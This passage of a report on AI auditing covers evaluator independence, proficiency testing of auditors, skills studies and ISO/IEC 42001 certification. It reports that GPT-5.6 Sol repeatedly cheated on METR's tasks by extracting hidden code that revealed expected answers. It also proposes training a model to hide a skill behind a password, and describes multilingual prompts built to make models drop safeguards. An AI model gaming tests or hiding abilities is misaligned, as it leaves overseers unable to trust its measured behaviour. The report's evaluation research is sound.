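For now, developers decide who is qualified to evaluate their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in frontier models, including how tests go wrong, and shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture could have difficulty meeting the Forum's rule against other significant business with the developer, because it also helps companies adopt Anthropic's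 models. The European Commission has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, but no official body yet tests frontier evaluators before a company gives them access.

### How much the method changes the answer

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol included an estimate of its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model kept cheating, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts:

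| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Two auditors could examine the same records, make no arithmetic errors and publish figures that differ by a factor of more than 20.

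Its estimate of progress at Anthropic is less fragile but also depends on method. By its main estimate, benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

In November 2024 governments ran a joint pilot test of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts that weren't in a text it had been told to use. They ran the tests on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and documented their methods so they could discuss how differences in procedure affected the results.

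The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The Network's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an exercise that Singapore, Japan and the UK led in February 2025 to test whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used prompts designed to make the models invade privacy, assist with crimes, infringe copyright or abandon their safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm, as did the reliability of the AI models that graded the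 answers, compared with human reviewers. An auditor who can't read Telugu and relies on an AI grader might therefore mistake a grading error for a fault in the model, or miss a real fault.

A later exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools. The Network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) covers leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States belongs to the Network but is not listed as a participant in this exercise or the one on languages.

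These exercises were good for finding faults in methods, but they don't show how often competent testers disagree. In the pilot, members debugged code and analysed results together. This was a sensible way to improve the tests, but it also removed disagreements that separate teams might have published. The Network reported lessons about procedure rather than the model's scores, and did not grade the institutes.

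Outsiders may be unable to repeat such tests exactly. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as questions about biological weapons or prompts that defeat safeguards. Publishing the questions could also let developers train models on them, which would spoil the test.

### Singapore's pilot with ordinary businesses

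Most companies that need an AI audit use someone else's model and connect it to their own documents and software. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its AI Verify Foundation studied this kind of system in a pilot that began in February 2025, and reported on it in May. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, based in Singapore and eight other places. Over 100 people from ten industries took part.

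The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains why a good test of the underlying model isn't enough. A hospital can tolerate fewer errors than a shop's customer service chatbot, and each connection to other data or software is another place where something can go wrong. If a chatbot quotes an outdated refund policy, a tester who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model invented the policy or accurately summarised an old document that the search software found.

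The pilot's main lessons were that testers should begin with the risks that matter for the particular use, expect to create test data because suitable data seldom exists, and examine the stages inside an application as well as its output. Another was that testers can use AI models to grade large numbers of answers, but that this takes skill and caution. Much of this work requires judgement that would be hard to measure with a multiple-choice exam.

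The Authority also drafted a starter kit of voluntary guidelines on testing for four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to attack. The kit would make a reasonable first syllabus for auditors of ordinary business applications.

The pilot could not establish which testing firms were good, because different firms examined different applications. If one firm reported ten faults and another reported two, the first may have been more thorough or may have tested a worse application. The pilot's participants had also volunteered, so they were probably more willing to share information than the vendors New York's auditors had to chase for it.

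### Proficiency testing

Medical and chemical laboratories have a well-established way to compare testers. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends the same item, such as a blood sample, to many laboratories, which analyse it without consulting one another. The organiser then compares each result with a reference value, often by using the formula

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) ÷ expected spread

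The expected spread is the standard deviation the organiser would accept among competent laboratories. By convention, a *z* between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory with a *z* below −3 or above 3 must find out what went wrong.

Bias audits would suit this kind of test well. An organiser could give 20 auditors the same stored copy of Larkfield's software and the same applicants' records. Suppose the correct impact ratio for women is 0.78 and the acceptable spread is 0.02. An auditor who reports 0.85 would have a *z* of 3.5, and her mistake would put the software's ratio above the four-fifths threshold. Such a test would have caught the auditors in New York who published ratios above 1.

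Dangerous abilities are harder to use for testing auditors, because a real frontier model has no reference value to check their results against, and the participants' average is not a reliable substitute. The organiser would instead need a model with a deliberately planted fault. For example, a developer could train a model to hide a harmless skill unless the user supplies a password, then see which auditors find the skill without the password.

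A fair test would need many hidden faults. Suppose a good auditor has an 80% chance of finding each fault, independently of the others, and a weak one has a 50% chance. With five faults and a pass mark of four, the good auditor fails 26% of the time and the weak one passes 19% of the time. With 20 faults and a pass mark of 14, those figures fall to about 9% and 6%. The organiser should also include sound components and penalise false alarms, or auditors could pass by reporting faults everywhere.

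The instructions given to auditors matter as much as the item they test. If an organiser had given several auditors the GPT-5.6 Sol records without a rule on cheating, their *z* scores would have reflected their choice of rule more than their skill. But if the organiser prescribes every step, the test measures only whether auditors can follow a procedure. A scheme could use one exercise with a fixed method to check accuracy, and another in which auditors choose their own method and defend it to an expert panel.

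Governments already have some of what they would need to compare auditors. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a programme that tests many models on the same data with the same metrics, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). To compare auditors instead of models, an organiser would have different auditors test the same model. The institutes in the international network could do this in their next joint exercise by working separately and comparing results only after everyone had submitted them.

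A proficiency test can't show how an auditor behaves when she believes nobody is checking. She may put her best staff on the test and give paying clients less attention. The organiser could reduce this problem by disguising some test items as ordinary jobs. That would be fairly easy with hiring software, but much harder at a frontier developer, where auditors expect to interview the people who built the model.

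## Interviews and surveys on the skills AI auditors need

A proficiency test can show whether an auditor finds faults, but its designers must first decide which skills to test. So far, the evidence for that decision has come mostly from interviews and surveys of practitioners. None of the main studies compared auditors' skills with the accuracy of their audits, so they are better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of what makes an audit good.

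### An early survey of the field

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, listed 438 people and 189 organisations that audited AI or did closely related work. They interviewed ten leading figures, sent a survey to all 189 organisations, and received 152 replies. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit. The others were mainly researchers and advocates. Ninety of the replies came from the United States.

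The auditors' work was mainly quantitative. More than three-quarters assessed a system's accuracy, fairness and statistical soundness, while about half looked at the company and the engineering process behind it. Fewer than 40% tested how well a system withstood deliberate attack. Just 7%, probably three or four people, used a standardised framework and set of tools, so an examiner would have had no common method to test.

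Respondents also disagreed about how much of a system an auditor needs to understand. Of all respondents, 74% rejected the view that a bias audit should look only at outcomes and ignore the code and methods. Only 33% of auditors who worked inside companies rejected it, as did only 38% of those with no contract with the company they audited, though each of these two groups had about a dozen members. A certification body would have to decide how much understanding to require. Calculating Larkfield's impact ratios requires statistics, but explaining why a ratio is low also requires the ability to read the code.

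Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, worried by contrast in her interview that some people working on AI ethics were technically competent but naive, and that a client who wanted a conveniently narrow audit could fool them. A statistics exam would not identify these people.

When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked survey respondents to rank 13 possible regulations, a law requiring audits came top and 75 people put accrediting auditors last. Some of those 75 could still want accreditation but think that mandatory audits should come first. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended a formal system for evaluating auditors, possibly including accreditation, but warned that accreditation could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups.

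Some of the auditors' problems had little to do with skill. Four-fifths had recommended changes that the auditee never made, and more than half of those working under contract said they lacked the access they needed to data or technical parts of the system.

### What practitioners mean by competence

The 15 interviews that Groves and colleagues held between November 2024 and February 2025 give a fuller picture of the work. The interviewees included auditors, model testers, members of standards bodies, and trainers. They agreed that auditors need technical fluency and knowledge of law and policy and of risk management. These areas are broad enough to fit almost any job in the field, so the interviewees' accounts of how auditors use that knowledge are more helpful.

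One of an auditor's tasks is to turn legal requirements into technical tests. If a law forbids unjustified discrimination in hiring, the team testing Larkfield's software must first decide which groups to compare, which stage of hiring to measure and how large a gap would matter. A lawyer may not know what the data can be used to measure, and a data scientist may not know which measurements would satisfy the law. Groves and colleagues therefore treat explaining one's work to people from other fields as a separate skill.

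Auditors also need to recognise where preparing for an audit ends and auditing begins. An auditor who cleaned Larkfield's data, for example, would later be checking her own work. Knowledge of society matters too, because someone who has studied how discrimination arises in housing markets is more likely to choose a sensible fairness test for software that allocates homes.

The skills an auditor needs depend on the system. Methods for finding bias in older predictive software like Larkfield's are fairly well established. A generative model may answer the same question differently each time, and changing a spelling or substituting a synonym can produce a very different answer, so its auditor has to design prompts, vary them and judge the whole range of responses. One interviewee estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative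 models. Even if the true figure is half that, a certificate earned by testing chatbots would be weak evidence of skill with agents.

A panel convened by ICAEW, a British accountancy body, in May 2025 reached similar conclusions. According to ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025), Cari Miller of the Center for Inclusive Change divided the work into three parts: a company's oversight of its AI, the system's performance, and its design, including how data flow through it. Miller thought that assessing performance required a data scientist, while an occupational psychologist might be suited to assessing oversight. Gareth James, a partner at EY, wanted anyone who assures an AI system to have used one and helped build one, a requirement that no one could meet through a written exam. The panelists were invited speakers, who are a poor sample of the profession.

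The UK government also worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to study the skills that AI auditors need. The summary in the UK government's roadmap gives no sample size or method, so it's hard to tell how far to trust the findings. They are more specific than the interviews about how roles differ:

- **All auditors** need to understand risks and how to reduce them, legal and ethical compliance, and the sector in which a system operates. They must also be able to judge a system's wider effects on society.
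- **Governance auditors** need more "soft skills", such as leadership and strategy.
- **Technical auditors** need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems.

The research also found that assurance firms relied on training their own auditors, because outside courses were expensive or had little practical use. People hoping to enter the field had no clear route.

### Who should do the certifying

Nearly everyone Groves and colleagues interviewed thought some form of certification or accreditation would be useful. They generally wanted governments or national accreditation schemes to support it, but disagreed on who should run it, and many suggested their own organisation.

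At least three of the 12 interviewees named in the paper by Groves and colleagues represent organisations that train or certify people in AI auditing or governance: ForHumanity, BABL AI and the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Their experience makes their views on skills useful, but their support for certification is weaker evidence because their organisations would gain customers if certificates became compulsory. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees had "potentially misaligned incentives".

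Other interviewees were more doubtful. One said that many people already doing the work had plenty of expertise and didn't need another certificate. If the best auditors don't get certified, a certificate could mark its holder as a beginner. Another interviewee said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it was hard to tell them apart. Customers therefore have the same lemons problem with certificates that they have with audits.

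Groves and colleagues recommend modular certification, in which auditors qualify in separate tracks, such as technical testing, risk management or law, and can add more during their careers. Privacy professionals can already earn a general certificate and later add one in healthcare. With modular certification, Larkfield's customer could check that the person who ran the bias tests had qualified in testing. Someone with a general certificate might have studied only governance.

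The tracks would have to be few enough for customers to understand, and their certificates would need expiry dates. Groves and colleagues mention toxicologists, who recertify every five years, but that would be far too long for a certificate in testing AI agents.

Someone must also be able to withdraw certificates from people who misuse them. Two interviewees suggested that regulators could do this, and another wanted UKAS to set the rules for accredited assurance providers.

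### Britain's decision to start with people

The UK government compared certifying people, certifying processes and accrediting firms, and judged that certifying people had the most potential to improve the market in the near term. Assurance firms, especially small ones, had reported trouble finding and keeping staff with the right mix of skills, and there was no recognised qualification to look for when hiring.

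The government considered the market too immature for certifying assurance methods or accrediting assurance firms, but it didn't reject either route. Firms often combine several methods to suit a client, so a certificate for one method would cover only part of the job. Their services also differ so much that it would be hard to write general accreditation requirements for all of them.

It also thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body. It planned to write a code of ethics and a skills framework first, and then work towards certification or registration. Auditing was likely to come first because it was more mature than other kinds of assurance. This order makes sense because a certification exam needs a syllabus, but it delays dealing with the problems that come from how firms are run and paid.

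Economic growth was a large part of the case. The government estimated that Britain's assurance market could grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to more than £18.8 billion by 2035, or about 30% a year, if barriers to AI adoption were removed. In the announcement that BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, published in June 2026, Sue Daley of the technology trade association techUK spoke of roughly six-fold growth over a decade. Even an accurate forecast would be a poor guide to how many auditors Britain needs, because the market includes software tools and many services other than audits. The whole sector employs an estimated 12,500 people.

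The government gave weak evidence that the industry wanted a profession. It wrote that demand was increasing, and gave as examples BCS's call for registration and certificates developed by the Alliance for Data Science Professionals. Both come from organisations that provide credentials, not from customers who buy audits.

The Engineering Council's *Industry news* describes a BCS report based on a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults, 82% of whom thought that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be professionally registered and held to independent standards. The question wasn't specifically about auditors, and respondents could agree without making a trade-off. Respondents to the 2022 survey had to choose between accreditation and other reforms, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

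There is less evidence from buyers. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK reports that investors, insurers and procurement teams are starting to ask for evidence of assurance. That doesn't show they would pay more for a certified auditor. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found limits on both the demand for assurance and the supply. Certifying more auditors would do little to increase demand unless customers were holding back because they didn't trust the available auditors.

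The government gives the UK Cyber Security Council as its example of how to build a profession. Cybersecurity employers faced a similar lack of common professional standards. The Council wrote a general standard for assessing people across the field, the Standard of Professional Competence and Commitment, and defined specialisms within the field. Employers can therefore check whether a candidate meets the general standard and has the skills for a particular job. AI auditing could copy this structure, with a common core for all auditors and separate specialisms in governance and technical testing.

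### The consortium's first months

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 for an initial year. BCS leads it, and the other members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. techUK leads a separate group that advises on behalf of industry.

According to BCS, the consortium's first-year tasks include writing a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow it. It will also produce a framework of skills and competencies, drawing on related fields such as cybersecurity and internal audit, and set out what information auditors need for each kind of work. It will recommend how to align the skills framework with those of other countries, and whether the profession should eventually use certification, registration or both.

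The register could mislead customers if it opens before the consortium has agreed on a test of skill. A person might join by promising to behave ethically, and customers might assume that somebody had checked her skills. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents made a similar mistake, believing that AI tools must be certified before going on sale. The consortium could reduce the risk by stating on each entry what, if anything, it has checked.

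The work on information access may be the most useful part. The government's list of what auditors might need includes training data, model parameters, records of updates and documents about oversight. If the consortium's guidelines can specify which of these a bias audit requires and which a governance audit requires, auditors will be able to cite them when a client refuses to share information. Clients would benefit too, since some worry about handing over more than necessary. But the guidelines will be voluntary unless the government later finds a way to enforce them, so a client with something to hide could ignore them.

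The consortium had not finished any of these tasks by late September 2026. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for an event on September 28, described the code, the skills framework and the map of information access as under way, and said the sector still had no agreed competency framework. That isn't surprising less than four months after the launch. The government has changed since then, and BCS's *Government policy* page reported a reorganisation of the departments that deal with technology. The September programme still said the consortium had the support of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which set it up.

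Several members of the consortium could gain from its decisions. BCS has called for AI practitioners to be required to register professionally, ideally with chartered status. It offers a certificate in building AI ethically, and has said its recommendations ["feature throughout the Roadmap"]. UKAS charges for accreditation, and BSI sells testing and certification. The consortium's evidence is also not entirely independent of its members, since the Ada Lovelace Institute co-published *Going pro?* and Adam Leon Smith, one of the independent experts, was interviewed for it.

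A profession would be hard to build without organisations like these, because few others know how to run a register or write a standard. The bigger gap is that none of the core members mainly represents customers or the people assessed by AI systems, although the Ada Lovelace Institute works in the public interest. Trade unions and groups that support job applicants might ask for different skills, such as finding out how a rejected applicant experienced the process.

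### Governance auditors and technical auditors

The studies support a skills profile with two tracks, governance and technical, and a shared core. Suppose a team is auditing Larkfield. The governance auditor reads the minutes and finds that managers approved version 4 of the software after a bias test. The technical auditor tests the copy that customers use and finds that it is version 5. Neither finding looks alarming alone, but together they show that Larkfield released a version without the approval its own rules require. The auditors will notice this only if each understands enough of the other's work to mention the version number.

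The following table sketches what each would need, and how an examiner might check it:

| Skill | Who needs it most | What an exam could test | What needs supervised practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and independence | Both | Spotting a forbidden tie to a client | Reporting a bad result when the client objects |
| Law and standards | Both | Choosing the rule that applies to a described system | Turning a vague duty into a workable test |
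| Knowledge of the sector | Both | Naming the main risks of, say, hiring software | Judging which errors matter to a particular client's applicants |
| Documents and interviews | Governance auditor | Finding a contradiction in a set of records | Getting a frank answer from nervous staff |
| Statistics | Technical auditor | Calculating impact ratios when data are missing | Deciding whether a client's data are fit to use |
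| Testing AI systems | Technical auditor | Finding planted faults in a practice system | Choosing what to test when time is short |
| Working across fields | Both | Explaining a test result in plain language | Resolving a disagreement within an audit team |

The sector requirement is the hardest to fit into a general certificate. An auditor of hiring software and an auditor of cancer-detection tools could use the same statistics but need almost no other knowledge in common. Adding sector modules to the certificate would probably be better than making every auditor learn a little about every sector. techUK is already working on one group of sectors. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) covers accountability and skills for AI in essential services.

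Technical auditors also need enough knowledge to question their own tools. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. An exam that let candidates run approved software and copy out the result would not test this knowledge. A better question would require candidates to explain what is wrong with a plausible score from an unsuitable measure.

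### Exams and supervised practice

Written exams suit the parts of the job that have right answers, such as calculating an impact ratio. They are cheap to run, and every candidate can be given the same questions.

A practical exam could work like a small proficiency test. A candidate could spend a day with a copy of a hiring tool, some company records and a few planted faults, then defend her report to an examiner. This would cost more to run, and the organisers would have to change the faults regularly so that candidates couldn't learn them from each other.

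Some skills show only in real work. An actor can play an evasive manager in an exam, but the candidate knows she won't lose a client. A newcomer could work on several real audits under an experienced auditor, and an outside assessor could read the newcomer's working papers. The assessor should judge the quality of the work and not just count the hours, since accounting's 150-hour rule shows that requiring more time can easily fail to produce better professionals.

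Supervised practice has drawbacks. EY, a large firm, has a programme called Client Zero that lets staff try out AI on the firm's own systems before they advise clients. A five-person firm can't easily do that, and a journalist who audits algorithms has nobody to supervise her. Groves and colleagues warn that demanding real-world experience could limit who can enter the field. If a supervisor softens findings to keep clients, her trainees will probably learn to do the same, so trainees should work under more than one supervisor.

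The bigger difficulty is finding supervisors in a field that has no certified auditors yet. A new scheme would be safer if its first supervisors had to pass the same practical exam as everyone else and submit some of their past audits for review. Admitting everyone with a few years of experience would include people whose published audits contained basic errors. Confidentiality agreements may keep auditors from sharing past work, as they did in 2022, when Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their methods or results and only seven provided any documentation. The scheme would therefore need clients' permission to look at old files, or would have to judge supervisors on new audits with an assessor present.

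## International standards and certificates for AI auditors

One branch of AI auditing, the audit of a company's AI management system, already has detailed international rules on who may do the work. These rules are good evidence of what auditors have to prove before they start, but much weaker evidence of how auditors behave, since a certification body can meet a clause on paper and apply it loosely.

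### Three standards behind one certificate

Suppose Larkfield, a fictional maker of hiring software, wants a certificate for its AI management system. Larkfield itself has to meet ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards, the IEC, published in December 2023. The standard covers leadership, risk management, day-to-day controls and monitoring results. An annex lists possible controls, and Larkfield's statement of applicability records which ones the company applies.

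The certification body has to meet two other standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1, from 2015, applies to bodies that certify management systems of any kind, from quality control to information security. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI and is intended for certifiers and the accreditors that check them (ISO/IEC, 2025).

India's accreditor, NABCB, has turned both texts into a form, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A certification body seeking accreditation must go through the form clause by clause and name the document that covers each requirement. Accreditors also watch audits in progress. In September 2025 UKAS was observing certification bodies in Britain, the United States, China and India.

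BSI (2025) presented ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers and said that the market was short of qualified auditors. Both concerns are reasonable, though BSI sells certification and benefits from rules that set it apart from unaccredited rivals.

The standard applies only to firms that certify AI management systems. Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at the accountancy body ICAEW, warns in its *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) that people sometimes think it covers all AI audits. Someone who calculates impact ratios in New York or tests a frontier model for dangerous abilities doesn't have to meet it.

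### What the auditors have to know

Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certification body may select an auditor only if she has:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI
- at least 24 hours of training that covered audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days, or three complete audits, of supervised work on management systems in the past five years
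- a record of keeping her knowledge up to date.

Most of these requirements measure time, which is easy to check but can be a poor guide to skill, as accounting's 150-hour rule showed. The year of AI work could be spent building models or writing policies about them. The earlier audits need not have involved AI, since audits of quality control count.

The knowledge requirements are more demanding. Every auditor must understand basic AI concepts, the life cycle of an AI system, ISO/IEC 42001 and the client's sector. The team as a whole must also understand machine learning methods, software development, data quality, bias, and the assessment of risks and impacts. ISO/IEC accepts that one person may not have all these skills, as did the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed.

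The team must also be able to trace any signs that a client's AI has seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system responsible, a requirement that comes close to a practical skill. For Larkfield, the team might start from a rejected applicant's complaint and find that nobody had been told to read complaints.

A certification body can bring in a technical expert, such as a specialist in speech recognition. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the expert may advise the team but not act as an auditor, and an auditor must accompany the expert. The auditors, who are trained in weighing evidence, therefore make the findings, but they may have to rely on an explanation they can't fully check.

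Team leaders need experience of audits under someone who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few such people existed in 2025, so for up to two years after the year of the standard's publication, a supervisor can qualify with three information security audits instead. As a result, some of the first team leaders will be learning to audit AI while they lead the audits.

### Rules on conflicts of interest

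A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not do their internal audits either, even under another name. Its auditors may point out room for improvement but not recommend particular solutions. It can teach public courses if they contain only generic information. The usual safeguard under ISO/IEC 17021-1 is to keep anyone who has advised a client off that client's audits for at least two years. These rules would have stopped some New York firms from selling both bias audits and advice on reducing bias.

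ISO/IEC also bans certification bodies from outsourcing these audits to other firms, but lets them hire individual auditors on contract. The ban makes it harder for a well-known body to put its name on an unknown firm's work.

The rules are less strict about the fee. Larkfield still chooses and pays its certifier, and neither standard limits how long the two can work together. The certifier must review its sources of income and show that financial pressure doesn't compromise its impartiality, which is hard to prove or disprove.

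It must also have insurance or an equivalent arrangement, with cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. Insurance makes compensation more likely for people harmed by a careless audit. In the false-pass model, though, it could lower the auditor's loss on exposure, L, unless the insurer raises premiums for careless firms.

### How many days an audit takes

ISO/IEC 42006 also has an annex on audit time. According to NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026), the calculation depends on whether the client produces AI, develops or provides it, uses it, or has several of these roles. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from a firm that sells certification, gives figures that include these:

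| People working on AI | Auditor days for a producer | Auditor days for a developer, provider or user | Auditor days for several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Sensiba defines a producer as a company responsible for the whole life cycle of its AI products, which fits Larkfield. With 12 people working on AI, Larkfield's audit would start from six auditor days, or three days for a team of two. The headcount includes contractors, part-timers and support staff such as IT, so a client that wanted a cheaper audit would have a reason to leave some of them out.

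The figures for producers match those that Intertek, a certification company, lists for information security audits of organisations with up to 175 people, which suggests that the drafters borrowed them instead of measuring how long AI audits take. Headcount is also a less sensible starting point for AI, because a dozen people can run software that scores millions of applicants. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, certifiers must also consider complexity and risk, so they can add audit days, but the client has to pay for them.

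### One certification from application to renewal

Larkfield first tells the certification body what it wants certified, which work it outsources and who has advised it on its management system. The body checks that it has suitable people for the job, then either accepts the application or explains why it declined.

A company can certify some of its products and leave out others, so a customer should check that the certificate covers the product it is buying. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered four named AI services. Within its chosen scope, however, Larkfield can't omit a significant process or risk.

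Before the audit, the certification body asks whether Larkfield intends to withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the body can't do an adequate audit without that material, it must tell Larkfield that the audit can't take place until they have agreed on access. New York's bias auditors had no such rule to cite when vendors refused them data. The rule is weak because the certification body itself judges what is adequate, and it loses a fee if it refuses to go ahead.

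Larkfield also learns the auditors' names and can object to any of them. The body has to change the team only if the objection is valid.

In **Stage 1**, the auditors examine the design of the system. They read Larkfield's AI policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability, and decide whether the company is ready for the main audit. They warn Larkfield of likely problems in a written report, and the company gets time to deal with them.

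**Stage 2** checks whether the system works in practice. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and read a sample of records. Suppose Larkfield's policy requires a bias test and a manager's approval before each release. An auditor might choose five of the past year's 20 releases and ask for the paperwork. If one has no approval, she records a nonconformity and the evidence for it.

Sampling saves time, but auditors can miss problems. If two of the 20 releases had no approval, a random sample of five would miss both 55% of the time. The auditors must tell the client at the closing meeting that their evidence came from a sample.

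Larkfield must then explain the cause of each nonconformity. The certification body has to verify that Larkfield has corrected any major nonconformity before issuing a certificate, and must repeat stage 2 if it can't verify this within six months. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough.

People who did not carry out the audit make the certification decision. This is a sensible protection against the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found, because the decision-makers haven't spent days with the client. But they work for the organisation that collects the fee, and they depend largely on what the auditors chose to write down. ISO/IEC requires whoever reviews the audit report to have AI knowledge, but lets a different person with more general knowledge make the final decision.

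After certification, auditors make shorter **surveillance** visits at least once a calendar year, except in renewal years. The first visit takes place within 12 months of the certification decision. The auditors look at complaints, internal audits, changes to the system and the correction of earlier faults. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, ended with no findings.

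**Renewal** requires an audit of the whole system before the three-year certificate expires. The certification body must suspend the certificate if Larkfield refuses a surveillance visit or seriously breaks the requirements. If Larkfield doesn't fix the problem in time, the body must withdraw the certificate or narrow its scope. The body can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint.

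Larkfield could release a dozen versions of its software between yearly visits. It must report major changes to its management system without delay, but a new version of the software may not count as such a change.

### What the certificate proves

A certificate is reasonable evidence that Larkfield had a management system that met ISO/IEC 42001 and that its staff followed it in the cases the auditors sampled. It doesn't establish that the CV-screening software is safe or fair. It also doesn't establish that Larkfield obeys the law, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 distinguishes certification from a legal compliance audit.

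To prevent misunderstandings, the standards require each certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and they forbid clients to print the certification mark on a product or its packaging. A customer who sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on Larkfield's website could still easily assume that somebody had tested the software.

Brown (2026) points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that a management-system audit won't catch a biased hiring model. A harsher criticism is that such audits reward paperwork. In Stage 2, auditors check whether a company follows its own policies, so a company with modest rules and tidy records may pass more easily than one with strict rules that it sometimes breaks. The European platform audits had a similar problem when platforms set their own benchmarks. An audit can also badly miss actual conditions,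 as it did at the Pakistani factory certified weeks before its fatal fire.

Defenders can point out that ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to check more than paperwork. They must determine whether the client's management system is effective and has achieved its objectives, and whether the client has identified the controls that its risks call for. If Larkfield had no policy on bias testing, an auditor could object even though no one had broken a company rule. Governance audits also find faults that software tests would miss, such as a complaints inbox that nobody reads.

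This defence is fair to the texts, but an auditor with six days and no obligation to run the software will find it much easier to confirm that a bias test took place than to judge its quality. The texts also can't show whether certified companies' systems do less harm. Researchers could study this by comparing the impact ratios of hiring tools from certified and uncertified vendors.

Brown wants to keep management-system audits and add audits of what AI systems do. Brown recommends conducting the added audits under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. Under this standard, an independent practitioner tests a claim against criteria that must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. For example, the claim that Larkfield's software is fair is too vague to test, but a practitioner could test the claim that women's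 impact ratio was at least 0.8 among last year's applicants, if Larkfield has the data.

The European Commission used ISAE 3000 as a benchmark for its platform audits. According to Brown, the large accounting firms could handle questions about procedures, but criteria for the behaviour of algorithms were largely missing. The standard also does not specify how many outputs an auditor should sample from a system that gives different answers each time. Brown's company, BABL AI, certifies algorithm auditors and would gain from more audits of this kind, but others found the same lack of criteria in the European reports.

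The two kinds of audit could eventually support one certificate. ISO/IEC allows a scheme that certifies AI products to use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so the product's auditors don't have to repeat the governance checks. The auditors would still need criteria for the product itself.

### How many certification bodies have accreditation

UKAS has finished its pilot for accrediting ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. In September 2025, seven certification bodies were close to accreditation and 12 more were applying. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* says its ordinary operations team now handles applications, using both ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006.

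The available counts are partial:

- **Britain:** UKAS has accredited at least three bodies. UKAS gave the first accreditation to BSI, and LRQA has since announced its own, as has ISOQAR, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026).
- **Australia and New Zealand:** their joint accreditor had accredited four bodies by September 2026, as Lagonsin (2026), in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, reported.
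- **United States and the Netherlands:** both countries' accreditors had accredited at least one body, BSI, by March 2026, according to BSI (2026).
- **Italy:** Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) reports that the national accreditor, Accredia, has accredited Bureau Veritas.

Adding these numbers together would count BSI three times. The total would also be a poor measure of capacity, because a body with two qualified auditors counts the same as one with 200.

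### How accreditors check certificates for individuals

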